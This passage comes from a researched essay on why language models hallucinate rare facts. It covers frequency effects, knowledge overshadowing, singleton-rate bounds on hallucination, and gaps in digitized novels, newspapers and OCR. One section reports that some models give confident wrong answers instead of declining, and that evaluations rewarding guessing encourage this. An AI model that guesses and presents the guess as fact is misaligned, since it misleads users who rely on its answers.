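Li also looked at why models recall some facts and not others. Across 78 questions about institutions and places, English Wikipedia page views had a correlation of 0.77 with the share of models that answered correctly. But fame helped more with names than with dates. For the most prominent subjects, models correctly answered 73% of questions about names and 47% of those about founding years. For the most obscure, the figures were 30% and 26%. Li attributes this to the fact that thousands of documents mention a famous bridge by name, but very few give its opening year. Models also did unusually well on the founding years of academic journals and unusually badly on those of towns, which may appear only in the history section of a single article.

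Li concludes that the important number is how many documents state the specific fact about the specific name. Li inferred this without counting those documents, but it agrees with Kandpal and colleagues' finding that documents about the subject alone are not enough. It may also help explain why models did best on institutions and places founded between 1900 and 1950 (40% correct on average) and much worse on those founded before 1800 (25%) or since 2000 (26%).

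Ambiguous names make the problem worse, because text about several people with the same name does not combine into knowledge of any one of them. Models recognized researchers with common East Asian surnames about half as often as researchers with distinctive names and similar citation counts.

Models don't always confabulate when they don't know a fact. When GPT-4.1 failed on a question in the three hardest tiers, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining 98 to 99% of the time. The small versions of GPT-5 did so in only 3 to 4% of their failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% of the questions in the fifth tier, and its successor Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85%. The amount of text strongly affects whether a model knows a fact, but the later stages of training strongly affect whether it makes up an answer when it doesn't. Li's main score treats refusals and wrong answers the same, so it measures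 knowledge but not honesty.

### How far larger models reach into the long tail

In the formula from Smith and colleagues, doubling a model's number of parameters adds 0.45 to the sum inside the function, about the same as a ninefold increase in the number of works on a topic. On this estimate, a model would need to be about 26 times larger to do as well on rural school dropout as it already does on climate change.

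Reaching high accuracy on the rare topic would take an enormous model. For a quality of 0.90, the published constants imply about 33 trillion parameters, while Smith and colleagues give about 50 trillion. Both figures are far beyond the size of the models Smith and colleagues fitted, so they are only rough estimates.

An older forecast was much more pessimistic. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated BLOOM's trend on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy, a million times as many as a trillion-parameter model has. (Their introduction gives 10¹⁵.) The forecast depended on later models learning from their text no better than BLOOM did. It now seems too pessimistic for subjects on Wikipedia, since Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all the facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, even those from the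 least-viewed pages.

Researchers in 2022 also disagreed about whether larger models do better on rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that they do, but Mallen and colleagues found little difference on their 4,000 least popular questions, on which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15% and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. An S-shaped curve of accuracy against model size would explain both results. If a fact is rare enough, all the available models are on the flat part at the bottom, where making them a few times larger has almost no effect. Accuracy improves noticeably only once models are large enough to reach the steep part.

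Better training methods have not overcome this. Newer small models match older large ones on tests of reasoning, but Li found no clear improvement in factual knowledge among open models of the same size between September 2023 and June 2026. Sturb and LawrenceC tried several ways to overturn the first version of this result and could not. Reasoning before answering added only 2.3 points on average and nothing in the hardest tier. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored.

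The formula makes no prediction for a fact that appears in no documents (*S* = 0), because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Adding parameters won't let a model reproduce the contents of an unscanned diary. For facts that appear in exactly one document, there is a mathematical lower bound on errors.

### How frequent associations displace rare ones

Rare facts seem hard to learn because little text covers them, but they can also lose out to something more common, as when Gemini turned a schoolgirl's diary into an account of the battle of Saipan. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) named this effect knowledge overshadowing in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. When a question contains several conditions, the model follows the one with the strongest associations and neglects the others. For example, when asked for a famous singer in North Korea,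 a model answered Kim Jong Un because his strong association with "famous" and "North Korea" outweighed "singer".

Zhang, Li and colleagues measured the effect in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) by training models from scratch on artificial sentences made from random tokens. They paired each type of sentence with another that shared most of its tokens but had a different ending. One type in each pair appeared 2 to 100 times as often as the other. They then gave each model the beginning of a rarer sentence and checked whether it produced the ending of the common one.

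The rate of such errors rose in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio, so going from 5:1 to 10:1 added about as many errors as going from 50:1 to 100:1. Every sentence in the training data was correct, so the models did not learn these errors from false text. Errors also increased when the two types shared more text relative to the text that distinguished them. For example, "a famous singer in North Korea is" differs from the same prompt about South Korea by only one of its seven words.

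Larger models also made more errors of this kind in the experiments with artificial sentences. This is compatible with the evidence that larger models know more rare facts, because the experiments tested an extreme case of competition. The artificial sentences were near-copies of one another, whereas most rare facts don't have a rival that shares almost all of their wording. In tests on real subjects, the benefits of size clearly outweighed any extra overshadowing, but a larger model may still be vulnerable where an obscure subject closely resembles a famous one.

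*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of competition in current model families. The test used 2,925 descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, each with an added fact that ruled one of them out. In one example, the model has to choose whether Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi is the physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity. The answer is Fermi, but special relativity is so closely associated with Einstein that a model may choose him despite the "not".

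The models came from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families and had no access to web search. Their error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37%, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. In many cases, a model that chose the wrong scientist answered correctly when the researchers asked about the relevant facts separately. More training text about Fermi might not have prevented those errors, because the model could already recall those facts.

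Hu and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their analysis, the odds of the wrong answer against the right one depend on how often each association appeared in training. If the wrong association was much more frequent, the model gives the wrong answer. But the proof assumes that the prompt does not change the balance between the two answers, which is close to assuming that the model ignores the deciding clue. The proof therefore describes what happens when a model takes this shortcut, but does not explain why many models avoid it most of the time.

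In a follow-up experiment in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) changed the frequencies directly. They invented 50 pairs of people, with each pair sharing four facts and differing in one. They then gave three small open models further training in which some of the shared facts appeared more often with one person than with the other. As the imbalance grew, the models increasingly preferred the person they had seen more often with the fact in the question. On the researchers' scale, the effect rose from 0.013 to 0.564 in Ministral-3, but only from 0.002 to 0.064 in Llama-3.2.

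This experiment complements the deletion experiment by Kandpal and colleagues, because the researchers added text and saw the answers change. The people were fictional, so the models could not have known about them beforehand. But the further training changed only the last part of each network, and ordinary pretraining might produce a weaker or stronger effect.

Strong associations do not always cause errors. Tong and colleagues found that associations were about equally strong in right and wrong answers. There was a larger difference in how often two clues in the same question pointed to different people, which happened in 19% of clue pairs when the answer was wrong and 14% when it was right. A frequent association usually helps, but it does harm when it points away from the correct answer.

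### Medical codes, where frequency hardly mattered

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) found almost no relationship between frequency and hallucination. The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary that gives every clinical concept a numeric code. The models had to supply the code for each marked phrase in hospital discharge summaries. Between 14% and 19% of the codes they gave did not exist in the current US edition.

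If rarity caused these inventions, models should have invented codes more often for rare conditions than for common ones. The correlation between a concept's frequency and its hallucination rate was statistically significant and in the expected direction, but at −0.04 it accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation. Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing system, so they have a reason to emphasize the models' failures but no obvious reason to play down the effect of frequency.

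The explanation may be that the researchers measured frequency in 100,000 discharge summaries, not in the models' training data. Their count measures how often doctors write about a condition, not how often a web page gives the condition together with its code. The researchers even had to use software to assign codes to the summaries before counting them. "Hypertension" is a very common word in medical text, but its SNOMED CT code may appear on few pages that a model has read. This would be an extreme version of the example of the famous bridge whose opening year is little known.

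The study also defined hallucination narrowly, counting only codes that do not exist. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right code 45% of the time and an invented one 14% of the time, so about 41% of its answers were real codes for the wrong concept. The correlation left out those mistakes, which may depend on frequency much more than invented codes do. Born and colleagues also appear to have used raw counts, whereas the studies that found strong effects mostly used logarithms. When a few concepts are hundreds of times more common than the rest, a correlation with raw counts can miss a real trend.

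The result is still a good reason not to use how common something is in the world as a measure of how often it appears in a model's training data. A better test would count the documents that contain both a condition and its code, as Kandpal and colleagues did for Dante and Florence. This would need a model with a public training corpus, such as Olmo. Zhang and colleagues have already used Olmo's corpus, Dolma, to compare errors with frequency.

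## The proof that facts seen once produce errors

Kandpal and colleagues needed a list of questions before they could count the documents that answered them. But a corpus also contains evidence about facts that nobody has listed. If many of its facts appear only once, its sources probably contain many others that it lacks. Statisticians have used this idea since the 1950s to estimate how much a sample leaves out. In 2023 the computer scientists Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used it to prove a lower limit on how often certain language models make false statements.

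### Estimating what a sample has missed

The Good–Turing estimate approximates the missing mass, the probability that the next item drawn from a source is one not yet seen. It equals the number of items seen exactly once divided by the total number of draws. Alan Turing devised it during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them are about people whose birthdays appear only once. The singleton rate is 2,000/10,000, or 20%, so about one in five further birthday statements from the same sources should be about someone whose birthday isn't in the corpus.

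To see why, remove one of the 10,000 statements at random and check whether the same birthday appears in the other 9,999. It will be missing only if the removed statement was a singleton, which has a 20% chance. The removed statement came from the same sources as the next one will, so it can stand in for the next one. The only difference is that the check uses 9,999 statements instead of 10,000, which hardly changes the probability.

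The algebra gives the same result. If each statement has probability *p* of giving a particular birthday, that birthday contributes *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ to the expected missing mass after *n* statements and *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected singleton rate. Summed over all birthdays, the two differ by at most 1/*n*.

The singleton rate is a share of statements, not of people. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 statements, of which 2,000 each concern a different person mentioned only once and the other 8,000 concern 500 celebrities. Then 80% of the 2,500 people are singletons, but the missing mass is still about 20% because singletons account for only 20% of the statements.

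The estimate works no matter how unevenly the sources mention different people. Kalai and colleagues quote a guarantee in their appendix that puts it within about five percentage points of the truth in this example, with 95% confidence. But the estimate assumes that every statement is an independent draw from the same unchanging sources.

### The Kalai–Vempala bound

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, considered a model under ideal conditions. Every training document is true and contains at most one fact. Nobody asks the model questions. It simply generates documents, and any false statement in them is a hallucination. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

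hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/*n*)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Singleton rate | Facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of documents |
| Miscalibration | How far the model's output departs from the frequencies in its sources, from 0 to 1 |
| e⁻ˢ | An upper limit on the ratio of true statements to false ones |
| δ | The accepted chance that the guarantee fails |
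| *n* | The number of training documents |

Calibration here describes how often a model generates statements, not the confidence stated in its answers. The proof groups all possible statements so that the model is about equally likely to generate any statement within a group. The model is calibrated if each group makes up the same share of its output as of the sources. Miscalibration is the amount of probability that would have to move between statements to make those shares match.

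The argument starts from the missing mass, which is the share of the sources' probability that falls on facts the corpus missed. If that share is 20%, a calibrated model must give nearly 20% of its own probability to statements that are not in the corpus. Far more of these statements are false than true, and nothing in the corpus distinguishes the two, so almost all of that probability goes to false statements.

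Kalai and Vempala illustrate the bound with posts about who ate what, where, when and why, such as one saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. False combinations outnumber true ones so heavily that the third term is close to zero. With 10,000 posts, a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 1%, the last term is 0.062. A perfectly calibrated model would then hallucinate in at least 13.8% of its posts.

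The formula works less well for birthdays. Each person has only 364 wrong dates, so the third term is 3/(0.01 × 364), or 0.82. Subtracting that from 0.20 gives a negative number, so the formula doesn't guarantee any errors in this case.

### The 2025 version, with questions and abstention

Kalai and Vempala later worked with two colleagues on a version that handles birthdays better. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues allow for questions and for the answer "I don't know". Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and the singleton rate counts questions that the training data answer exactly once. With 99% probability,

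error rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *n*)/√*n*

Here *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays, *E* is 364 and the third term is now only 0.005. The last term allows for chance variation in the sample and is large for small corpora. The table shows what the formula guarantees for a perfectly calibrated model when the singleton rate is 20%.

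| Birthday statements in the corpus | Last term | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 | No guarantee |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 0.005 | 18.9% |

The proof begins by turning a model that generates answers into one that judges them. Half the items in its test are true statements from the sources, and half are random wrong answers. The model accepts a date if it gives that date a probability above 1/364, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when generating answers is at least about twice its error rate on this test.

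The model can fail the test by accepting a wrong date. This means it gives that date a probability above 1/364, so it generates the date at least that often. The factor of two arises because wrong answers make up half the test items, so each wrong date for a person has a weight of only half of 1/364 in the test.

The model can also fail by rejecting a right answer. A calibrated model must give the rejected answers, in total, as much probability as the sources do. The right answers among them can receive very little of this, because each has a low probability and a question has at most two acceptable answers, the true date and "I don't know". Nearly all of the rest goes to wrong dates.

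Suppose a person's birthday is not in the training data. The model's probabilities cannot depend on that birthday, so we can treat it as drawn at random after training. If the model accepts 100 of the 365 dates, it has a 265/365 chance of rejecting the true date, and on average it accepts 100/365 of the wrong ones. Because the test is half true and half false, the model's expected error rate is half the sum of those fractions, which is exactly one half. The result is the same however many dates the model accepts, so no strategy beats tossing a coin on average.

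The model's overall error rate on the test is therefore at least about half the missing mass. Doubling that bound gives the missing mass, which Good–Turing estimation lets us replace with the singleton rate.

The guaranteed errors concern people who are absent from the corpus, not the singletons. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple calibrated model that memorizes every birthday in the corpus, including those that appear only once, and picks a random date for everyone else. When the singleton rate is 20%, this model's error rate is at most about 19.9% plus a small allowance for chance, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum. Kandpal and colleagues found that real models also recall many rare facts badly, and those errors add to the minimum.

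### Why pretraining produces calibration, and how a model can escape the bound

The bound matters for real models because pretraining pushes them towards calibration. Suppose a model gives too much total probability to the answers above the threshold. Lowering all of those probabilities by the same small percentage would then improve its predictions of the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that such rescaling stops helping only when the mismatch is zero. They also reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that it was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

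The limit therefore applies to base models, which have only been through pretraining, and does not make hallucination inevitable for a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that answers questions using a calculator and a database of answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is not calibrated in their sense, because it does not reproduce the variety of its sources. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the paper published in *Nature* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), attributes the errors that remain after later training partly to tests that reward guessing.

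### Arbitrary facts and facts that follow from a rule

The theorem covers arbitrary facts such as birthdays, but not systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523. A model that has never seen that comparison can still learn the rule for comparing numbers from other examples. Models can also get systematic facts wrong, but for other reasons. For instance, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. A reasoning model from the same company counted correctly by spelling out the word.

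Many facts are partly predictable. If somebody eats the same lunch every day, a model can learn the habit and correctly state what they ate on a day that no document describes. Kalai and Vempala exclude such people from their example. A person's country is also partly predictable, because a name often suggests it.

Academic references are arbitrary, but Kalai and Vempala expected few of them to appear only once in the training data. Even an article that nobody cites usually appears on its author's CV and in several indexes. The theorem therefore does little to explain why models often invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggested that models may lack the capacity to store so many references. Smith and colleagues' later finding that larger models give better references fits that explanation.

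The bound also applies to each type of fact separately, so a model could have a high minimum error rate for lunches and a minimum near zero for journal articles. No published figure gives either minimum, because none of these papers counts singletons in a real pretraining corpus. The 20% for birthdays is hypothetical. Developers remove duplicate documents before training, which can turn a repeated fact into a singleton even though the sources are just as complete.

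### Experiments with controlled singleton rates

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, avoided this problem by creating the training data themselves. In their simplest experiment, each fact was a record from the film database IMDb, listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They repeated some records much more often than others, then drew 10,000 at random to train each model. They set the singleton rate by changing how unevenly they repeated the records.

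The models were bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it. Such a model can start a record with one film's details and finish it with another's. A record with the cast of *Dune: Part Two* and Christopher Nolan as director would count as a hallucination, because Denis Villeneuve directed the film.

As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to 50%. The minimum hallucination rate would have been much higher for a perfectly calibrated model, because the formula subtracts miscalibration, which rose with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied with the model and the data, so the singleton rate alone does not predict how often a model will hallucinate.

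The researchers then deliberately made some models less calibrated by giving extra weight to a few training records. Adding weight to 312 records, about 6% of the data, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The models became more likely to produce those records and less likely to produce doubtful combinations. The singleton rate stayed the same, so this is good evidence that calibration affects hallucination independently of that rate.

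For a more realistic test, Miao and Kearns generated 10,000 fictional biographies, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job and employer. They further trained four small transformer models (two T5 and two GPT-2) on these biographies, at singleton rates between 15.5% and 99.8%. Lower rates led to fewer hallucinations and faster learning.

With a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut T5-Small's hallucinations by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy when completing prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is" stayed about the same, but would have kept improving slightly without the repetition.

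The 40% reduction did not carry over to GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of most current chatbots. Repeating facts near the end of training made the GPT-2 models hallucinate more. Repeating them at the beginning reduced hallucinations by 8 to 10%, and doing both had little or no effect. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model might start to mention the repeated facts where they do not belong. Their experiments support the theorem's general prediction but do not provide a reliable way to reduce hallucinations in large models.

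### What the bound does and does not establish

Poor calibration alone does not keep a model from hallucinating. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, studied a simpler property, the innovation rate, which is the probability that a model produces a statement that is not in its training data. If all the training data are true, a model that only repeats them never hallucinates, so every hallucination is an innovation. They also proved that a model that innovates at all will almost certainly hallucinate.

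The proof assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. If there are at most a million true statements and a trillion unseen ones, each unseen statement has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being true. A model that guesses among them will therefore almost certainly produce mostly falsehoods, whether it spreads its guesses widely or always makes the same one.

Das and Srivastava distinguish whether hallucinations will occur from how often they will occur. The main Kalai–Vempala result also assumes that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency in the sources. Without that assumption, one of the terms subtracted in the bound grows with the corpus until the bound no longer guarantees any hallucination, so enough training data might still have eliminated it. Das and Srivastava rule this out for any model that continues to innovate, because nearly all of its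 innovations will be false however large the corpus is.

But without the assumption about frequencies, the proof guarantees only a tiny minimum hallucination rate for a calibrated model. The bound divides the missing mass by *K* + 1, where *K* is the largest possible number of true statements. With a missing mass of 20% and a million true statements, the guaranteed minimum is about one in five million. The evidence that a calibrated model will sometimes hallucinate is therefore stronger than the evidence that it will do so at about the singleton rate.

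Das and Srivastava also trained simple models on 2,350 short customer reviews. Innovation and hallucination rates rose together, whether a person or one of four language models judged the output. This is weak support for the theory, because the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, so a fluent review of a meal that nobody ate would pass. When Das and Srivastava repeated Miao and Kearns's test with fictional biographies, every innovation was a hallucination, but models that looked at least three items back rarely innovated and mostly repeated complete records from the training data.

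Assuming that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is reasonable for birthdays but clearly wrong for science. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out that this assumption would leave a model practically no chance of discovering anything, yet AI models have contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in mathematics. They therefore assume that a small set of unseen statements is much more plausible than the rest. If each of those has a 50% chance of being true, a model that chooses among them will make, on average, one discovery for every hallucination.

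They tested this by training gpt-oss-20b, an open model, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. A "singleton" was a combination of elements, such as iron and oxygen, that appeared in only one training example. When the training set had more singletons, the model proposed more correct formulas that it had not seen, and also more false ones. The number of correct new formulas still rose when the researchers kept the number of different combinations fixed. A high singleton rate can therefore help a model find patterns that extend beyond its training examples, even though it also leads to more errors.

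### People who have no online records

The theorem is about facts that a corpus happened to miss. Das and Srivastava explain why extending it to knowledge that nobody has digitized is a problem. In the Kalai–Vempala framework, a fact is any statement that the sources could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would be "hallucinating" whenever it made a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even if a parish register proved the statement true. Kalai and Vempala note that they could define truth separately without changing their result, but the singleton rate would still measure only what the sources might produce next.

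The 10,000 birthday statements in the earlier example all concern people with online records. Suppose the example also included 10,000 people whose birthdays appear only in unscanned paper registers. The corpus contains no statements about them, so it would still have 10,000 statements and 2,000 singletons, a singleton rate of 20%. The rate would be the same if the second group contained a million people. The Good–Turing estimate is still valid because it concerns the next statement from the same sources, which has zero probability of being about anyone in the second group.

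Suppose a crawler then collects much more text from the same websites, until the singleton rate falls to 1%. The corpus is now nearly complete for the first group but still contains nothing about the second. The table shows the share of wrong answers from a model that remembers every birthday it has seen and guesses the rest. The figures hold if people ask about members of the first group as often as the sources mention them.

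| Singleton rate | No questions about the offline group | 10% about the offline group | 50% about the offline group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 28% | 60% |
| 1% | 1% | 11% | 50% |

Even with a singleton rate of 1%, a model could often need to guess birthdays if users ask about people without online records. A guess about one of those people is wrong 364 times out of 365, whatever the singleton rate.

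The 2025 version includes questions, but it does not solve this problem because it assumes that the questions in the training data have the same distribution as those users ask, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. If the training data contained questions about the offline group with the answer "I don't know", a calibrated model could learn to give that answer. But websites rarely mention people only to say that nothing is known about them.

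One step of the proof does apply to the offline group. A model's answer cannot depend on a birthday that is absent from its training data, whether a crawler missed the page or nobody ever scanned the register. In both cases, we can imagine drawing the birthday at random after training, so a guess will nearly always be wrong. This gives us a sound reason to expect guesses about arbitrary undigitized facts to fail. The theorem does not show how many such facts there are, how often people ask about them, or whether a chatbot will guess instead of abstaining.

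The boundary between the two groups can also move. No part of Setsuko's diary could appear in a web crawl until Sand's article put a few of its sentences online.

Suppose an archive now publishes the 10,000 missing birthdays on an open website, each on a single page, and a crawler copies them all. The corpus then has 20,000 statements and 12,000 singletons, so its singleton rate rises from 20% to 60%, even though it now includes every birthday in the offline group instead of none. The new rate also overstates how much is still missing, because Good–Turing estimation treats the new pages as a random sample from a larger supply, when the archive has no more birthdays to publish.

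The singleton rate therefore cannot replace an independent list as a way to measure coverage.

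## Which novels of the 1830s have been scanned

Complete, independent lists of publications are rare, but bibliographers have compiled them for new novels published in the British Isles in some years of the nineteenth century. In *What Library Digitization Leaves Out*, Riddell and Bassett (2019) searched online for the novels on the 1836 and 1838 lists.

### Looking for 126 novels

Riddell and Bassett searched for all 94 novels on the list for 1838. In case 1838 was unusual, they added a random sample of 32 of the 90 novels from 1836. A novel here is a work of prose fiction of at least 90 pages, not written mainly for children under 13.

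The search covered Google Books, the Internet Archive, the British Library and HathiTrust, a shared digital collection run by research libraries. A novel counted as scanned if at least one of the four had its first edition. Many novels came out in two or three volumes, and all of the volumes had to be there.

The researchers found 106 of the 126 novels, or 84%.

| Author | Single-volume novels found | Multivolume novels found |
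|---|---|---|
| Woman | 19 of 28 (68%) | 20 of 22 (91%) |
| Man | 17 of 20 (85%) | 42 of 44 (95%) |
| Unknown | 5 of 9 (56%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |

Single-volume novels by women make up 22% of the list but 45% of the missing novels (nine of 20). Part of the difference between men and women comes from format, since women published a larger share of their novels than men did in a single volume, the less prestigious format.

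Some of these groups are very small, so Riddell and Bassett used a statistical model that pulls each group's rate towards the others. If a group has *N* novels and *y* of them are online, the estimated rate is (*y* + α)/(*N* + α + β), where the model estimates α and β from all six groups. The results are close to those from adding four imaginary novels to each group, three of them scanned. The rate for the three multivolume novels by unknown authors is then 86% instead of an implausible 100%. The estimated rate is 69% for women's single-volume novels and 94% for men's multivolume novels, and the model gives a 99% probability that the second rate is higher.

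The effect on a whole collection is modest. Women wrote 40% of the novels on the list and 37% of those online. A sample of novels from the digital libraries would include about a sixth too few single-volume novels by women and 13% too many multivolume novels by men.

### Why the list has to be complete

Without the bibliographies, the researchers would have found 106 novels and not known about the other 20. Earlier work often used a library catalogue instead. Riddell and Bassett describe one such study, which took 398 books from the catalogue of the Boston Athenæum and found 59% of them in Google Books. But a catalogue omits every book the library never acquired, and other libraries may lack those books too. With a complete list, researchers can compare digital libraries by the percentage of the listed books each one holds, and count the books that none of them has.

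Even a careful bibliography can miss novels. A handful from 1800 to 1829 were found after the publication of a bibliography that experts had believed complete. Overlooked novels are probably also less likely to be online, so the true share could be slightly below 84%.

For language models, though, the figure may be too low. Riddell and Bassett were studying the history of publishing, so they counted only first editions. A model could learn a novel's plot just as well from a later reprint, and some of the 20 missing novels may be online in that form. Libraries may also have scanned more of the first editions since the study.

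### Collecting and scanning

A novel can be missing from the digitized record because the libraries that scanned their books never owned it, or because they owned it and did not scan it. The British Library's scans help to separate these causes, because the law required publishers to send the library a copy of every new book. If it received them all, any novel missing from its scans was either left unscanned or later lost.

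Among single-volume novels, the British Library had scanned 18 of 31 by women and 14 of 27 by men, so there is no sign that it favoured men. But it had scanned none of the 37 multivolume novels from 1836 that Riddell and Bassett checked, though it had scanned 20 of the 51 from 1838. If format made no difference, the chance of finding none from 1836 would be about 1 in 13,000. Riddell and Bassett have no explanation for the 1836 gap.

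Other libraries filled most of that gap. The main sample included 18 multivolume novels from 1836, and at least 14 of them were online elsewhere, judging by the study's numbers. American libraries are a likely source. They had no right to free copies of British books, so somebody had to think a novel worth shipping across the Atlantic. Riddell and Bassett suspect that this kind of choice explains some of the difference between men and women, but they did not check which libraries owned which books.

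Novels are also an easy case for digitization, because publishers often printed thousands of copies and several libraries each had a legal right to one. A small newspaper, by contrast, might survive only as a few issues in one building.

### How newspapers are chosen

Many newspaper scanning projects work from microfilm, so they can only consider newspapers that somebody has already filmed. The largest free collection in the United States is Chronicling America, run by the Library of Congress. Institutions in each state choose what to contribute, and they tend to favour newspapers of record with long and fairly complete runs. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it makes a paper less likely to be included if it lasted only a few months or its issues are scattered.

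Black newspapers had less money than most and often faced political persecution, which affected how many issues survive. *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* reports that Chronicling America now has 344 African American newspapers. Howard University's Black Press Archives hold more than 2,000 titles on 2,847 reels of microfilm, and the university aims to put 60% of the collection online. These figures don't give a coverage rate, because Howard's holdings are not a complete list and the two collections overlap by an unknown amount. Measuring coverage would require checking both collections against a full bibliography of the Black press, as Riddell and Bassett did for novels.

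### When a machine cannot read the page

A scanned newspaper adds little to a text corpus if the OCR fails. The usual measure of OCR quality is the character error rate, the number of corrections needed per character. If errors fall at random, about 77% of five-letter words come out intact at a 5% error rate, but only 3% do at 50%.

Error rates that high still occur. Around 80% of German documents from 1800 to 1941 used Blackletter, an ornate type, and according to the OCR survey, modern systems without special training get 50 to 70% of its characters wrong. In one project, training on the right material reduced errors on nineteenth-century Gothic type by 84%.

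Layout causes a different kind of failure. *The North Star*, Frederick Douglass's antislavery newspaper, had seven columns of very small type. Software that reads straight across such a page joins the first line of one article to the first line of the next, so the sentences are nonsense even though every word may be correct. According to the survey, scrambled columns can still produce a perfect character error rate. That is true if the test scores each line separately. If it compares the whole page in order, the rate will rise, but readers can't tell from the rate alone whether the software misread the letters or the columns.

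Three OCR systems failed in different ways on a page of *The Weekly Advocate*, a Black newspaper published in New York in 1837. Tesseract read across the columns and mixed poetry with civic reports. Surya got stuck repeating strings of characters. The newest, olmOCR 2, replaced some names with invented text. The test used a single page and had no correct transcription for comparison, so it shows how the systems can fail but gives no error rates. It also did not include a white-owned newspaper with similar type and columns, which might have caused the same problems.

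Their stronger evidence is about what developers test. They screened 78 papers published between 2006 and 2025 and found that Black newspapers rarely appear in training data or benchmarks. None of the seven major benchmarks they compared in detail specifically covers Black newspapers, though one is devoted to historical Arabic documents. Developers trained several well-known systems on the same collection of tobacco-industry documents, about 42 million pages released through lawsuits. A developer can therefore report excellent results without knowing how the software handles a newspaper from 1837. On one benchmark, olmOCR 2 scored 82.3% on old mathematics scans but only 47.7% on historical scans in general.

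The problem extends beyond the Black press. *Reading the unreadable* (2025) describes a collection of six British periodicals, with about 84,000 pages spanning most of the nineteenth century. Scholars had access to the images, but the first attempt at OCR failed, and researchers have been trying to recover the text since.

A developer's quality filters may remove garbled text, and if they don't, a misspelled name adds little to what a language model learns about that person. The invented names from olmOCR 2 are worse because they look like good text. A model trained on them could repeat a false name that appears in the digitized record, and a reader could detect the error only by checking the scanned image.

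### A million volumes from Harvard

Library scans were once hard for AI developers to obtain in bulk. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection prepared to give developers that access, drawn from books Google scanned at Harvard from 2006 onwards. The catalogue lists 1,075,899 volumes in more than 250 languages. The public release contains the text of 983,004 out-of-copyright volumes, about 242 billion tokens.

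| Century of publication | Volumes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1700 | 884 | 0.1% |
| 1700s | 13,232 | 1.2% |
| 1800s | 470,468 | 43.7% |
| 1900s | 243,977 | 22.7% |
| 2000s | 1,043 | 0.1% |
| No usable date, including periodicals | 346,295 | 32.2% |

Of the volumes with a usable date, 89% appeared between 1820 and 1920. The peak decade is 1900 to 1909, with 131,338 volumes. The 1930s have only 4,960, probably because most books from that decade were still in copyright when Google was scanning.

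English accounts for 47% of the volumes, German for 15% and French for 13%. There are 6,086 volumes in Chinese and 3,337 in Arabic, and Harvard has more in Icelandic (2,340) than in Japanese (1,850). No language native to sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia is among the 30 most common in the catalogue. These figures cover what Harvard bought and Google scanned, which is very different from what the world published.

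The researchers also ran language-detection software on the text and found 379 languages, counting passages within books, but that count may not be reliable. The software attributed 539 million tokens to Nigerian Pidgin, more than it found in Armenian, and 652 million to Interlingua, an artificial language published in 1951. Nearly all of those attributions must be mistakes, since the collection is mostly from before 1920. Bad OCR could be one cause, since a garbled page does not look much like any language. Cargnelutti and colleagues warn that detection is never fully accurate, and the catalogue is a better guide to the rarer languages.

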